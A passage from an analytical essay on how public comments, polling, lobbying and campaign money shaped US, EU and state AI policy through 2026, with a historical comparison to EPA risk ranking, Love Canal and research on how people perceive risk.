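Companies also had other ways to reach officials. Tran and colleagues point to industry's advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony before Congress. A company that met with White House staff and sent in a comment might have influenced the plan through the meeting alone.

The strongest evidence of influence would be a specific proposal in the comments that the administration had not favored before and then included in the plan. Pressure on states with strict AI laws is one candidate. Carvão and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the federal government in their comments to override such laws, and the plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds. But between the comments and the plan, Republicans in Congress, with White House support, tried and failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, so the idea may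 have reached the plan without the comments. Education and training are poor candidates because President Biden's order on AI had also included them.

NIST is another possible case. The agency had been losing staff and money, yet the plan gave it many new tasks. A significant number of organizations had praised its guidance on AI risk in their comments, which may have helped persuade officials that companies found the agency useful. But officials needed some agency with technical expertise, so they might have chosen NIST anyway.

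Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, a newsletter post by someone who worked on the plan in government, credits other federal agencies with sharpening and strengthening it. The post also thanks the thousands of people who commented, but it is less specific about their contribution, which leaves open what the comments changed.

Industry was also divided. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked the government to require safety tests if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks. Microsoft and IBM supported rules that vary with the level of risk. According to IFP, frontier developers as a group concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided discussing evidence of risks. The plan was closer to that common position than to what the more cautious companies wanted, so it makes little sense to say that industry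 as a whole won or lost.

### Who brings evidence to AI proceedings?

Tran and colleagues studied a wider set of proceedings and looked at what commenters supplied rather than what they obtained. They searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model." They kept 40 proceedings from the 208 results, all strongly related to AI and followed by a government response to the comments, such as a report or guidance. They reduced the 13,698 comments to 2,664, mainly by dropping those under two pages.

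The Action Plan comments are probably part of this collection, because the researchers downloaded comments from NITRD's website. If all 10,068 are included, they make up nearly three-quarters of the collection, and the other 39 proceedings received an average of about 93 comments each. The many short comments from individuals would then mostly reflect one unusual episode rather than typical AI consultations.

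The researchers used a language model to extract every source that commenters cited, then estimated how the number of citations varied by type of commenter. Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. They also accounted for differences between proceedings and for organizations that commented several times.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
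|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.4 times | 9.6 |

The differences among the last four groups could be due to chance, but businesses cited significantly fewer sources than all four. Businesses also relied heavily on websites, which they cited about six times as often as research articles. Universities cited research roughly eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses, which suggests that firms leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

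About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, and no type of commenter did so reliably more than the others. Still, 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% were preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. But peer review takes months or years and AI research moves quickly, so many preprints are simply recent.

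Tran and colleagues think these results conflict with the AI industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy, since the companies cite so little. Their method does not measure the quality of the citations. A university that cites ten weak papers scores higher than a company that cites one decisive experiment, and a link to a "website" may lead to a detailed technical report or a blog post.

### Why two studies disagree about information capture

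Tran and colleagues doubt that comments alone produce information capture in AI policy, because businesses did not supply more technical material than other commenters. Spangher and colleagues see signs of it in federal rules generally, where industry and its lawyers concentrate on economic and legal arguments.

The two results are compatible because the studies measure different things. If a chipmaker writes, without citing anything, that a new reporting requirement would cost it $40 million a year, the comment counts as zero evidence in the citation study but as an economic claim in the study of arguments. An agency that has to estimate the rule's costs would probably need to address that claim. A company can therefore influence a cost estimate with a number that nobody else can check and that a citation count would miss. Unpublished internal data may be the most valuable information a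 company has.

The citation study's method also makes this kind of capture harder to detect. Wagner's theory is partly about overwhelming an agency with material, but Tran and colleagues removed reports and other supplementary documents attached to comments because they wanted only sources that commenters cited directly. The effect on the overall results is probably small, since only 165 submissions had more than one attachment and many of the extra files were duplicates.

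The type of proceeding matters more. Wagner's theory is about staff who have to work through everything in a rule's file, but staff handling a request for information can stop reading, and many of the proceedings in the AI collection had not resulted in regulation. We should therefore expect weak signs of information capture at this stage, even if the theory is right about final rules. The result is not evidence that capture will stay weak if agencies begin to write binding rules on AI.

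Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what effect the citations had on regulators. They attribute the risk to the few organizations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence, not to industry as a whole. But self-citation is only a warning sign, since the organization that knows most about a subject has often written the best research on it.

### Consultations on a draft

The effect of comments is easier to trace when officials publish a draft first, because anyone can compare it with the final version. California did this with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to prepare the report. They published a draft with a feedback form in March 2025, and the final version came out in June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

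The group received just over 60 submissions, compared with more than 10,000 for the Action Plan. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The final report summarizes the criticisms and lists the changes to each chapter. Many people commented on the draft's treatment of *compute thresholds*, which apply a rule only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Some considered them necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly, but all agreed that the thresholds had serious flaws. In the final version, the group strengthened its warning against relying on training computation alone and added a discussion of whether forcing companies to disclose information would violate their freedom of speech.

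Bommasani and colleagues said that they still disagreed with many of the criticisms. Some commenters had objected to comparisons with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, because AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. The group did not match particular changes to particular commenters, and it attributed the revisions to further review and rapid developments in AI as well as to feedback. So even in this case, where the text moved in a direction some commenters wanted, we can't be sure that the comments caused the changes.

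This design works better for technical questions than for public priorities. The group had already decided not to cover AI's effects on jobs or the environmental effects of data centers. People who cared most about those subjects could write in, but their comments could only go into a list of topics for future work. For public opinion, the report cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. Using a survey to measure opinion and comments to find mistakes avoids treating 60 self-selected respondents as representative of the state.

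How officials advertise a consultation also affects who takes part. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, and finds that all three governments relied heavily on official websites to ask for comments. The American consultation, on AI models that anyone can download, also accepted comments by mail and telephone, but people who never visit government websites would have heard about it only from a campaign group or the news.

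The European Union gave outsiders a larger role than California did by inviting them to help draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), lawmakers added general-purpose AI late in their work on the EU's AI Act and so left the obligations vague. The code was supposed to explain how a company could meet them. Close to 1,000 people and organizations took part, and independent experts chaired the process and published successive drafts.

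*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code, and that companies kept considerable discretion over how to comply. Model providers had separate workshops with the chairs, and campaign groups complained that this gave them privileged access. Shortly before the final version appeared in July 2025, the commentators Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued that American firms were weakening the code. Defenders of the workshops could reply that only the companies knew what tests they could run. Both points may be true, since the companies had expertise the drafters needed and an interest in lighter duties.

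The companies' bargaining power in Europe came partly from their expertise and partly from their freedom not to sign the code. The obligations in the AI Act are mandatory, but signing the code is voluntary, so the drafters had to produce something that the main developers would accept. Meta announced within days of publication that it would not sign. A campaign group that disliked the final text could criticize it but could not threaten to stay out, because the code did not apply to it.

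## Which AI concerns do people feel most strongly about, and do laws follow them?

Polls can show how many people share commenters' worries. They can also give some idea of how strongly people feel, although the answer depends heavily on how the pollster asks.

### Broad worries and strong ones

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but nearly all of them left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, roughly a third of the 6% who ranked it there. Rounding makes that share a rough estimate, but it suggests that most voters who care most about AI have something other than extinction in mind.

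Job replacement was still Americans' main fear about AI in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. A month later, in the survey that Labow described, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that roughly eight in ten of the same people wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Most also wanted it to limit environmental harm and help the economy grow. About half gave priority to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

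Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but that the public was much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Democrats and Republicans disagree more about how serious the risks are than about keeping AI under human control. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

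These answers show how widespread each worry is, but not how intense. The share of people for whom AI is a priority varies enormously with the question:

| Date (2026) | Question, in short | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May–June | Is AI one of your top two issues? | 6% |
| October | Is AI one of the five issues the president and Congress should focus on? | 21% |
| October | Is data center construction extremely important to your vote for Congress? | 30% |
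| October | Is AI among the most important issues for your vote? | 35% |
| November | Were AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in your vote? | 56% |

The 6% comes from Jain and the 21% from Navigator Research. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported the 30% and 35%, which come from Gallup and AP-NORC. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll for the 56%.

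Some of the increase is probably real, since AI became more salient during the year. But the 21% and the 35% both come from October. The two lowest figures come from questions that forced people to choose, much like the limited budget of credits that Cavaillé and colleagues found the best guide to who would act. Without such a limit, 85% named the economy and 84% the cost of living, so 35% for AI is low. In the exit poll, too, more voters named corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*.

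Concern about data centers seems to be the strongest AI concern relative to its size. In the Gallup survey, 30% of registered voters rated data center construction extremely important, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran, an ongoing war. Quinnipiac found 72% against building a data center in their community and 21% in favor. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac's business school, as saying that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address." None of these figures measures worry about children or deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos and recordings made with AI), although many state laws address both.

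### Do political messages move people to act?

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a politician could turn a broad worry about AI into a strong one by talking about it. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, and randomly assigned most of them to read one of three statements by an invented politician about AI, automation and the economy. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. The remaining 3,304 people read nothing.

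The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and offered three real Change.org petitions that matched the three statements. Among those who had read none of the statements, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added to or subtracted from these figures.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
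|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No reliable change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI changes which policies people want but makes them less likely to act. The optimistic and balanced statements did reduce signing, but the pessimistic one, which is closest to what campaigners against AI say, neither discouraged nor encouraged it. The drop was concentrated among people with no clear opinion beforehand, and a message about new jobs or an uncertain future may have given them a reason to wait.

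Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed on the website, roughly one in fourteen of those who had promised to. Of the people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. So the people most willing to act were mostly moderate, unlike the campaign group members Claassen and Nicholson studied. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so they measured the statements' effect on promises to sign, not on signing.

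The study provides little evidence about other worries, because all three statements concerned the economy. The effects on policy opinions had also disappeared about two months later, when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again. The researchers did the work before AI became a prominent political issue in the United States. They suggested that parties avoided AI because it did not divide voters sharply and nobody knew who would win or lose from it. Two years later, candidates from both parties were campaigning on it.

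### Who organized for the 2026 midterms?

Much of the money for those campaigns came through *super PACs*, groups that may spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage divides AI politics into six factions, three of which spent substantial sums in the midterms.

| Groups | Main funders | Aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
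| Public First | Anthropic, its staff and its chief executive | Binding safety rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

In the count Gage uses, the industry's side spent $27.9 million and the other two factions spent $44.4 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a total of $79 million from a different tracker. Under Olson's theory, we would expect the companies to outspend everyone else, but companies were on both sides. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First. The figures leave out lobbying, and Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent.

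The most expensive race was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's frontier safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending did not obviously produce a friendlier member of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, the two networks spent 42% of their primary money on this race. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped raise AI as an issue.

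A group's win rate is a poor measure of its power, because the group can choose safe races. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won the seat.

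The safety and populist groups' successes call for the same caution. Nine of the ten candidates that the populist groups opposed were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First is a better test because it backed candidates from both parties. If its money had mattered a lot, the Republicans it backed should have done better than they did. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. That is compatible with the exit poll, since people who were going to vote Democratic anyway could still name AI as a major reason.

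Local votes on data centers are much easier to interpret, because people were voting on the issue itself. The industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures in ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits opposition to data centers with shaping some key races for higher office. In the local votes, the vocal group and the majority wanted the same thing, so nothing was distorted if the standard is what the majority wanted.

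Gage's scheme has no separate faction for artists or parents, though artists had made themselves heard in the comments on the AI Action Plan, and parents through lawsuits and child safety groups. Hashim expects the election to change Congress even though AI did not decide it, because members now have less reason to fear the industry's money. Hill's model implies that politicians' beliefs about voters matter even when those beliefs are wrong.

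### What the states made into law

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so most of the evidence about which concerns become law comes from the states. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 1,208 state AI bills and 144 new laws in 2025, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. Of the 144 laws, 67 (47%) were about deepfakes. Only 28 put duties on private companies, and most of those were limited to one industry or use.

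In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 159 AI laws for 2025, though the total depends heavily on which laws qualify. By July 1, 2026, states had passed 109 more, along with 28 on data centers. Companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, were the busiest topic. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills about them and passed 14.

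The data center total was about the same as the 27 at that point in 2025, but the content of the laws had changed. For about 15 years, states had done little about data centers except give them tax breaks. In 2026, Oklahoma made electricity companies create special rates so that other customers would not pay for the power lines and plants that data centers need. Alabama began reviewing large electricity contracts, Idaho limited where data centers could buy cooling water, and Washington removed a tax exemption. In Wilson's terms, policy had shifted from quietly favoring a few companies to open conflict. Maine's legislature voted for a temporary ban, but a veto stopped it.

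The number of laws does not rise steadily with the strength of public feeling, as a comparison of six subjects shows:

| Subject | Evidence of public concern | State action |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Main fear; about 8 in 10 want the government to protect workers | Not among the five most common topics of bills in 2025 |
| Data centers | 72% oppose one locally; 30% call the issue extremely important to their vote | 28 laws in the first half of 2026 |
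| Companion chatbots | Lawsuits by parents | 14 laws in the first half of 2026 |
| Deepfakes | Not measured in the polls above | 67 laws in 2025 |
| Catastrophes caused by frontier AI | 73% concerned about human survival, but few put AI first | Laws in California and New York in 2025 |
| Government's own use of AI | Not measured in the polls above | 20% of bills in 2025, the largest group |

The last row comes from *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) and covers bills on how state agencies buy, list and audit AI systems. The public seems unlikely to campaign for an inventory of an agency's software, so this large group of bills counts against the idea that legislators simply respond to the most intense opinion. Few became law, though. New York's legislators introduced 30, and one that passed requires agencies to disclose their AI tools and protects public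 employees' jobs and union contracts, so an organized group had an obvious stake in it.

### From a lawsuit to fourteen chatbot laws

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on the website Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. She also testified in favor of a California bill on companion chatbots, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. New York had passed its own law that spring. According to Brennen, both laws require companies to warn users that the chatbot is not human, and both address self-harm and sexual content involving minors.

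On the day Newsom signed the California law, he vetoed a stricter bill backed by Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents on media and technology. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that the group was soon promoting a ballot measure on AI and child safety. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) found more than 60 chatbot bills under discussion in 30 states early in 2026. Fourteen had passed by July, eight in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. The parties disagreed mostly about how strictly companies should check users' ages and involve parents.

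In this case, states quickly passed laws in response to a visible harm. A parent who could name the victim, the company and the product gave legislators a specific problem to solve, and other states could start from the text of California's and New York's laws.

### The frontier law that few voters asked for

There was no such witness for catastrophic risk. In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to test whether the models could cause mass harm, and let the state sue developers who did not take enough care. A few AI safety groups sponsored the bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

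In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill that dropped most of the liability and focused on disclosure, as the report had recommended. Newsom signed it that September. Developers must now publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan explain that the law covers outcomes such as a single incident that kills more than fifty people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the bill that Bores had co-written only on the condition that legislators amend it to nearly match California's.

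These laws are a counterexample to the claim that legislators act only on what voters rank highest. They are a weaker counterexample to claims about organized opinion, because a small number of committed people drafted, sponsored and defended the bills. This was what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, with Wiener as the entrepreneur. Polls suggested that most people would approve, but the companies' opposition made the result much milder than the original proposal. The chatbot laws spread to 14 states within months, while frontier rules have moved slowly. By July 2026, only Illinois was about to join California and New York, with a bill that added yearly outside audits. Connecticut had adopted one part, protection for employees who report dangers.

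### The Senate's 99–1 vote

The states could do all this because Congress had refused to stop them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. Senators then tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists. Critics called the exceptions too weak, and Blackburn abandoned the deal. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

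Senators were less united than the margin suggests, since Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. The deal broke up over the exceptions Blackburn had sought for children and artists, two concerns with identifiable victims and well-known advocates. But removing the ban also protected state laws that covered much more, along with the states' power to regulate frontier AI, which few people were loudly defending at the time. An intense group can therefore protect rules against larger risks without intending to.

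President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to consider withholding broadband money from states with burdensome ones. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* called the order a challenge to the will of voters in both Republican and Democratic states. Only 29 states had passed AI laws by July 2026, compared with 39 by the same point a year earlier, so the order may have had some effect. But Brennen found no simple link to party or to the amount of broadband money at stake.

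The order also said Washington should leave some kinds of state law alone, including those on child safety and data centers. States were busiest on those subjects in 2026, perhaps partly because such laws were safe from federal lawsuits. Brennen thinks the subjects would have attracted attention anyway, and the White House may have exempted them because they were popular.

### Other reasons why visible harms produce more laws

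Jamison and Palacios Figueroa explain the pattern more simply, arguing that states first governed their own use of AI and then regulated harms that are easy to see and enforce against. A sexual deepfake has a victim and a maker, and it often resembles an existing crime. Legislators can write a short law against it that prosecutors can use and both parties can vote for, as they did in Michigan. A rule against losing control of a future AI system has none of these advantages, however much people care about the risk.

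Strong, widespread concern about jobs has not been enough to produce many state laws protecting workers from AI. This is perhaps because it is hard to prove that AI caused a particular layoff, and because people who agree about the danger disagree about the remedy. Similarly, Battiston and colleagues found that reading the pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention, but raised support for regulation, redistribution and education only about as much as the other two statements did. Readers of the pessimistic and optimistic statements did clearly differ on taxing companies that use robots.

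Counting laws also gives a poor idea of how much regulation there is. A state's criminal law mostly applies only within its borders, so every state that wants to punish deepfakes needs its own statute. Few companies develop frontier models, and most of the leading American ones are based in California, so a single law there reaches them. Sixty-seven laws on deepfakes and two on frontier safety therefore don't show that legislators consider deepfakes more than thirty times as important. It would be better to compare what each law requires and how well the state enforces it.

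Colorado shows why it is hard to choose between these explanations. In 2024 it passed a broad law against discrimination by automated systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In 2026, after years of debate, legislators cut the law back sharply, and Brennen describes a near-total collapse of such protections across the states. Applicants whom a program rejects unfairly usually never find out, so the harm is hard to define and prove, which fits Jamison and Palacios Figueroa's explanation. But people who don't know they were harmed also can't sue, testify or join a group, while the companies that would have to comply know exactly what the law would cost them.

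## Have other hazards been regulated by alarm instead of by size?

State legislators have mostly written AI laws about harms people can see. To judge whether this has delayed action on larger risks, we would need to know how large each risk is, and nobody has good figures for AI. Environmental regulators had somewhat better figures, and in 1986 the EPA began checking its priorities against them.

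### The EPA ranks its own problems

Lee Thomas, then head of the EPA, asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare 31 problems, from abandoned waste dumps to global warming. The agency published their findings in *Unfinished Business* (1987). Morgenstern (1987), then director of the agency's policy analysis office, describes the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*.

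The staff split into four groups, covering cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" losses such as damage to buildings. Each group ranked the problems by its own kind of risk, and nobody tried to combine the four rankings. The groups considered only the risk that remained under existing controls. They ignored how easily the agency could reduce a risk, the benefits of the activity that caused it, and whether the people exposed had accepted it or bore an unfair share.

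Much of the ranking was educated guesswork. The staff had reasonable data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants and almost none on hundreds or thousands of others, so they had to guess whether those 30 were the worst or just the best studied.

The agency then compared the rankings with how it divided its own effort and with national polls the Roper Organization conducted between 1984 and 1986. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, published the poll results in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987). The table shows some of the largest mismatches.

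| Problem | Staff's estimate of the risk | Public's ranking, out of 15 | EPA's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | 1 | High |
| Chemicals at work | High for health | 6 | Low |
| Pesticides on food | High to medium overall | 7 | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10 | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11 | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | 15 | Low |

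Morgenstern concluded that the EPA's priorities followed public opinion more closely than they followed the estimated risks. The match wasn't perfect, since the public ranked accidents at chemical plants third, yet Morgenstern listed accidental releases of toxic chemicals among the areas where the agency did little. Public opinion also doesn't explain all of the low effort, because other agencies were mainly responsible for consumer products and workplaces, and the EPA had no clear authority over indoor air.

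Public concern influenced the EPA partly through Congress, which responded by passing laws that the agency had to carry out. According to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, the EPA worked under about a dozen environmental statutes with different standards, which left it little freedom to set priorities across them.

A low rank also doesn't prove the agency was wasting its effort. Morgenstern points out that industrial water pollution looked like a modest risk partly because the agency had spent years controlling it, and that the risk might have grown again if the agency had stopped. This defense works less well for hazardous waste, which looked like a modest risk even though the agency had not spent much on it.

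In Allen's account of the polls, 76% of respondents called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their home to threaten their health. Most of the concern must have come from what people had heard about other places.

### A second opinion in 1990

Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked the agency's outside science advisers to check the rankings. In EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), their committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers praised the staff for comparing risks at all, but doubted that anyone had the data to rank the 31 problems with confidence. The staff had chosen the problems to match existing laws and programs, so the list mixed pollutants (such as those in the air), sources of pollution (such as mining) and groups of people (such as workers). It also left out problems that no program covered, including the loss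 of wildlife habitat.

The committee named eight high-risk problems rather than producing another full ranking. Habitat destruction, species extinction, damage to the ozone layer and climate change threatened ecosystems, while outdoor air pollution, chemicals at work, indoor pollution and contaminated drinking water threatened health. The committee left out pesticides on food and chemicals in consumer products, which the staff had ranked high, because the data on them were weaker.

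Hazardous waste sites did not make the list either, and the committee rated groundwater pollution a low risk to ecosystems. So neither group of experts ranked the public's greatest concern near the top, even though they used different methods. The two groups were not fully independent, since the committee started from the staff's work and also relied heavily on judgment.

The committee recommended that the EPA direct its efforts to wherever it could reduce risk the most, and reflect this in its budget as far as the law allowed. Reilly (1990), *Aiming Before We Shoot*, the speech releasing the report, called for a national debate about priorities.

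### How alarm feeds on itself

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how waste dumps could have become the public's main environmental worry. They start from the *availability heuristic*, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an *availability cascade*, people's reactions to a danger bring it to mind more easily for others, so more people believe in it and talk about it.

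A cascade usually combines two processes, the first of which is informational. Suppose two neighbors notice a smell in their basements and decide it is dangerous. A third, who has seen nothing worrying, may sensibly defer to them. A fourth then hears three worried neighbors, although the third has added no evidence. By the twentieth, the whole street seems to agree, though only the first two neighbors had any evidence.

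In the second process, which is reputational, people who doubt the danger keep quiet or pretend to agree because they don't want to seem callous. This is close to Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence, except that Kuran and Sunstein are explaining how people come to believe a risk is serious.

Kuran and Sunstein call people *availability entrepreneurs* if they understand how cascades work and try to start one. Such people may be sincere, and they can be on any side of politics. Their examples include corporations that publicize enormous damages awards because they want to limit lawsuits.

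Their main case is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, a chemical company filled an old canal there with more than 21,000 tons of waste, covered it with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were later built in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears. Early in 1978, the EPA confirmed low levels of cancer-causing chemicals in nearby basements but said they were not a threat.

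That June, a resident named Lois Gibbs read the newspaper stories and started taking a petition door to door. She became president of the homeowners' association and later appeared on national television. The local health department handed out test results without explaining what the numbers meant, so the results reassured nobody. In August, the state health commissioner declared "a great and imminent peril" and asked for the temporary relocation of pregnant women and children under two. Other residents asked why the area was safe for them if it was dangerous for a two-year-old. The governor, who faced a close election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense, and President Carter declared an emergency.

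Scientists began to say within days that officials had overstated the danger, but this did not calm the public. In 1980 someone leaked a study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page before other scientists had reviewed it. Reviewers later rejected the study as flawed. In May 1980, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. By then 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean them up, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion.

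Kuran and Sunstein cite later studies by New York State, federal agencies and others that found no unusual illness or contamination. They compare the cost with the very little that governments had spent on smoking, which was killing roughly 400,000 Americans a year.

Kuran and Sunstein's account needs some caution, as it draws heavily on Gibbs's own books and on one by Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who was skeptical of many environmental scares. The EPA was already drafting a waste law before the publicity. Officials in August 1978 didn't have the later studies, and moving small children away from a leaking dump was a reasonable precaution. The case against a national program costing billions is stronger than the case against the first evacuation. Kuran and Sunstein accept that readers may dispute particular cases, and think cascades sometimes do good by forcing attention to neglected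 problems.

Love Canal also differs from the gun control case because Gibbs and the other residents persuaded the majority, whereas in Hill's model an intense minority beats a majority that never changes its mind. Superfund therefore did not go against majority opinion. If Kuran and Sunstein are right about the evidence, it was a mistake only when judged by expected harm.

### What people mean by "risk"

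Publicity explains how a fear spreads, but some hazards frighten people more than others that get the same publicity. In *Rating the Risks*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters, college students, members of a service club and a group of experts to rate how risky 30 activities and technologies were. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and anything twice as risky a 20.

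For 25 of the items, the researchers could compare the ratings with estimated deaths per year. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay people's ratings followed the estimates only moderately. The League members and the students rated nuclear power the riskiest item, while the experts thought it much less risky.

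The lay groups' judgments reflected more than their estimates of deaths in a normal year. When the researchers asked about a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. A government-sponsored safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, with odds of about 2 million to one against it in any year.

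Respondents also rated each hazard on nine other qualities, such as whether people chose to face it, whether they could control it and how much they dreaded it. The League members' and students' risk ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, how likely an accident was to be fatal, and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' risk ratings.

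The nine qualities reduced to two underlying ones, which Slovic called dread and the unknown in his 1987 article *Perception of Risk*. Dreaded hazards are uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. Unknown hazards are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Dread mattered more than the unknown, and the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

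This fits much of the mismatch that the EPA found. Allen notes that the pollution in a waste dump is intrusive, nobody nearby agreed to it, and people can blame a company for it. Pollution inside the home comes from familiar products that people chose to buy. The task force had deliberately left these qualities out, so the staff and the public were partly judging different things.

### Is the public making a mistake?

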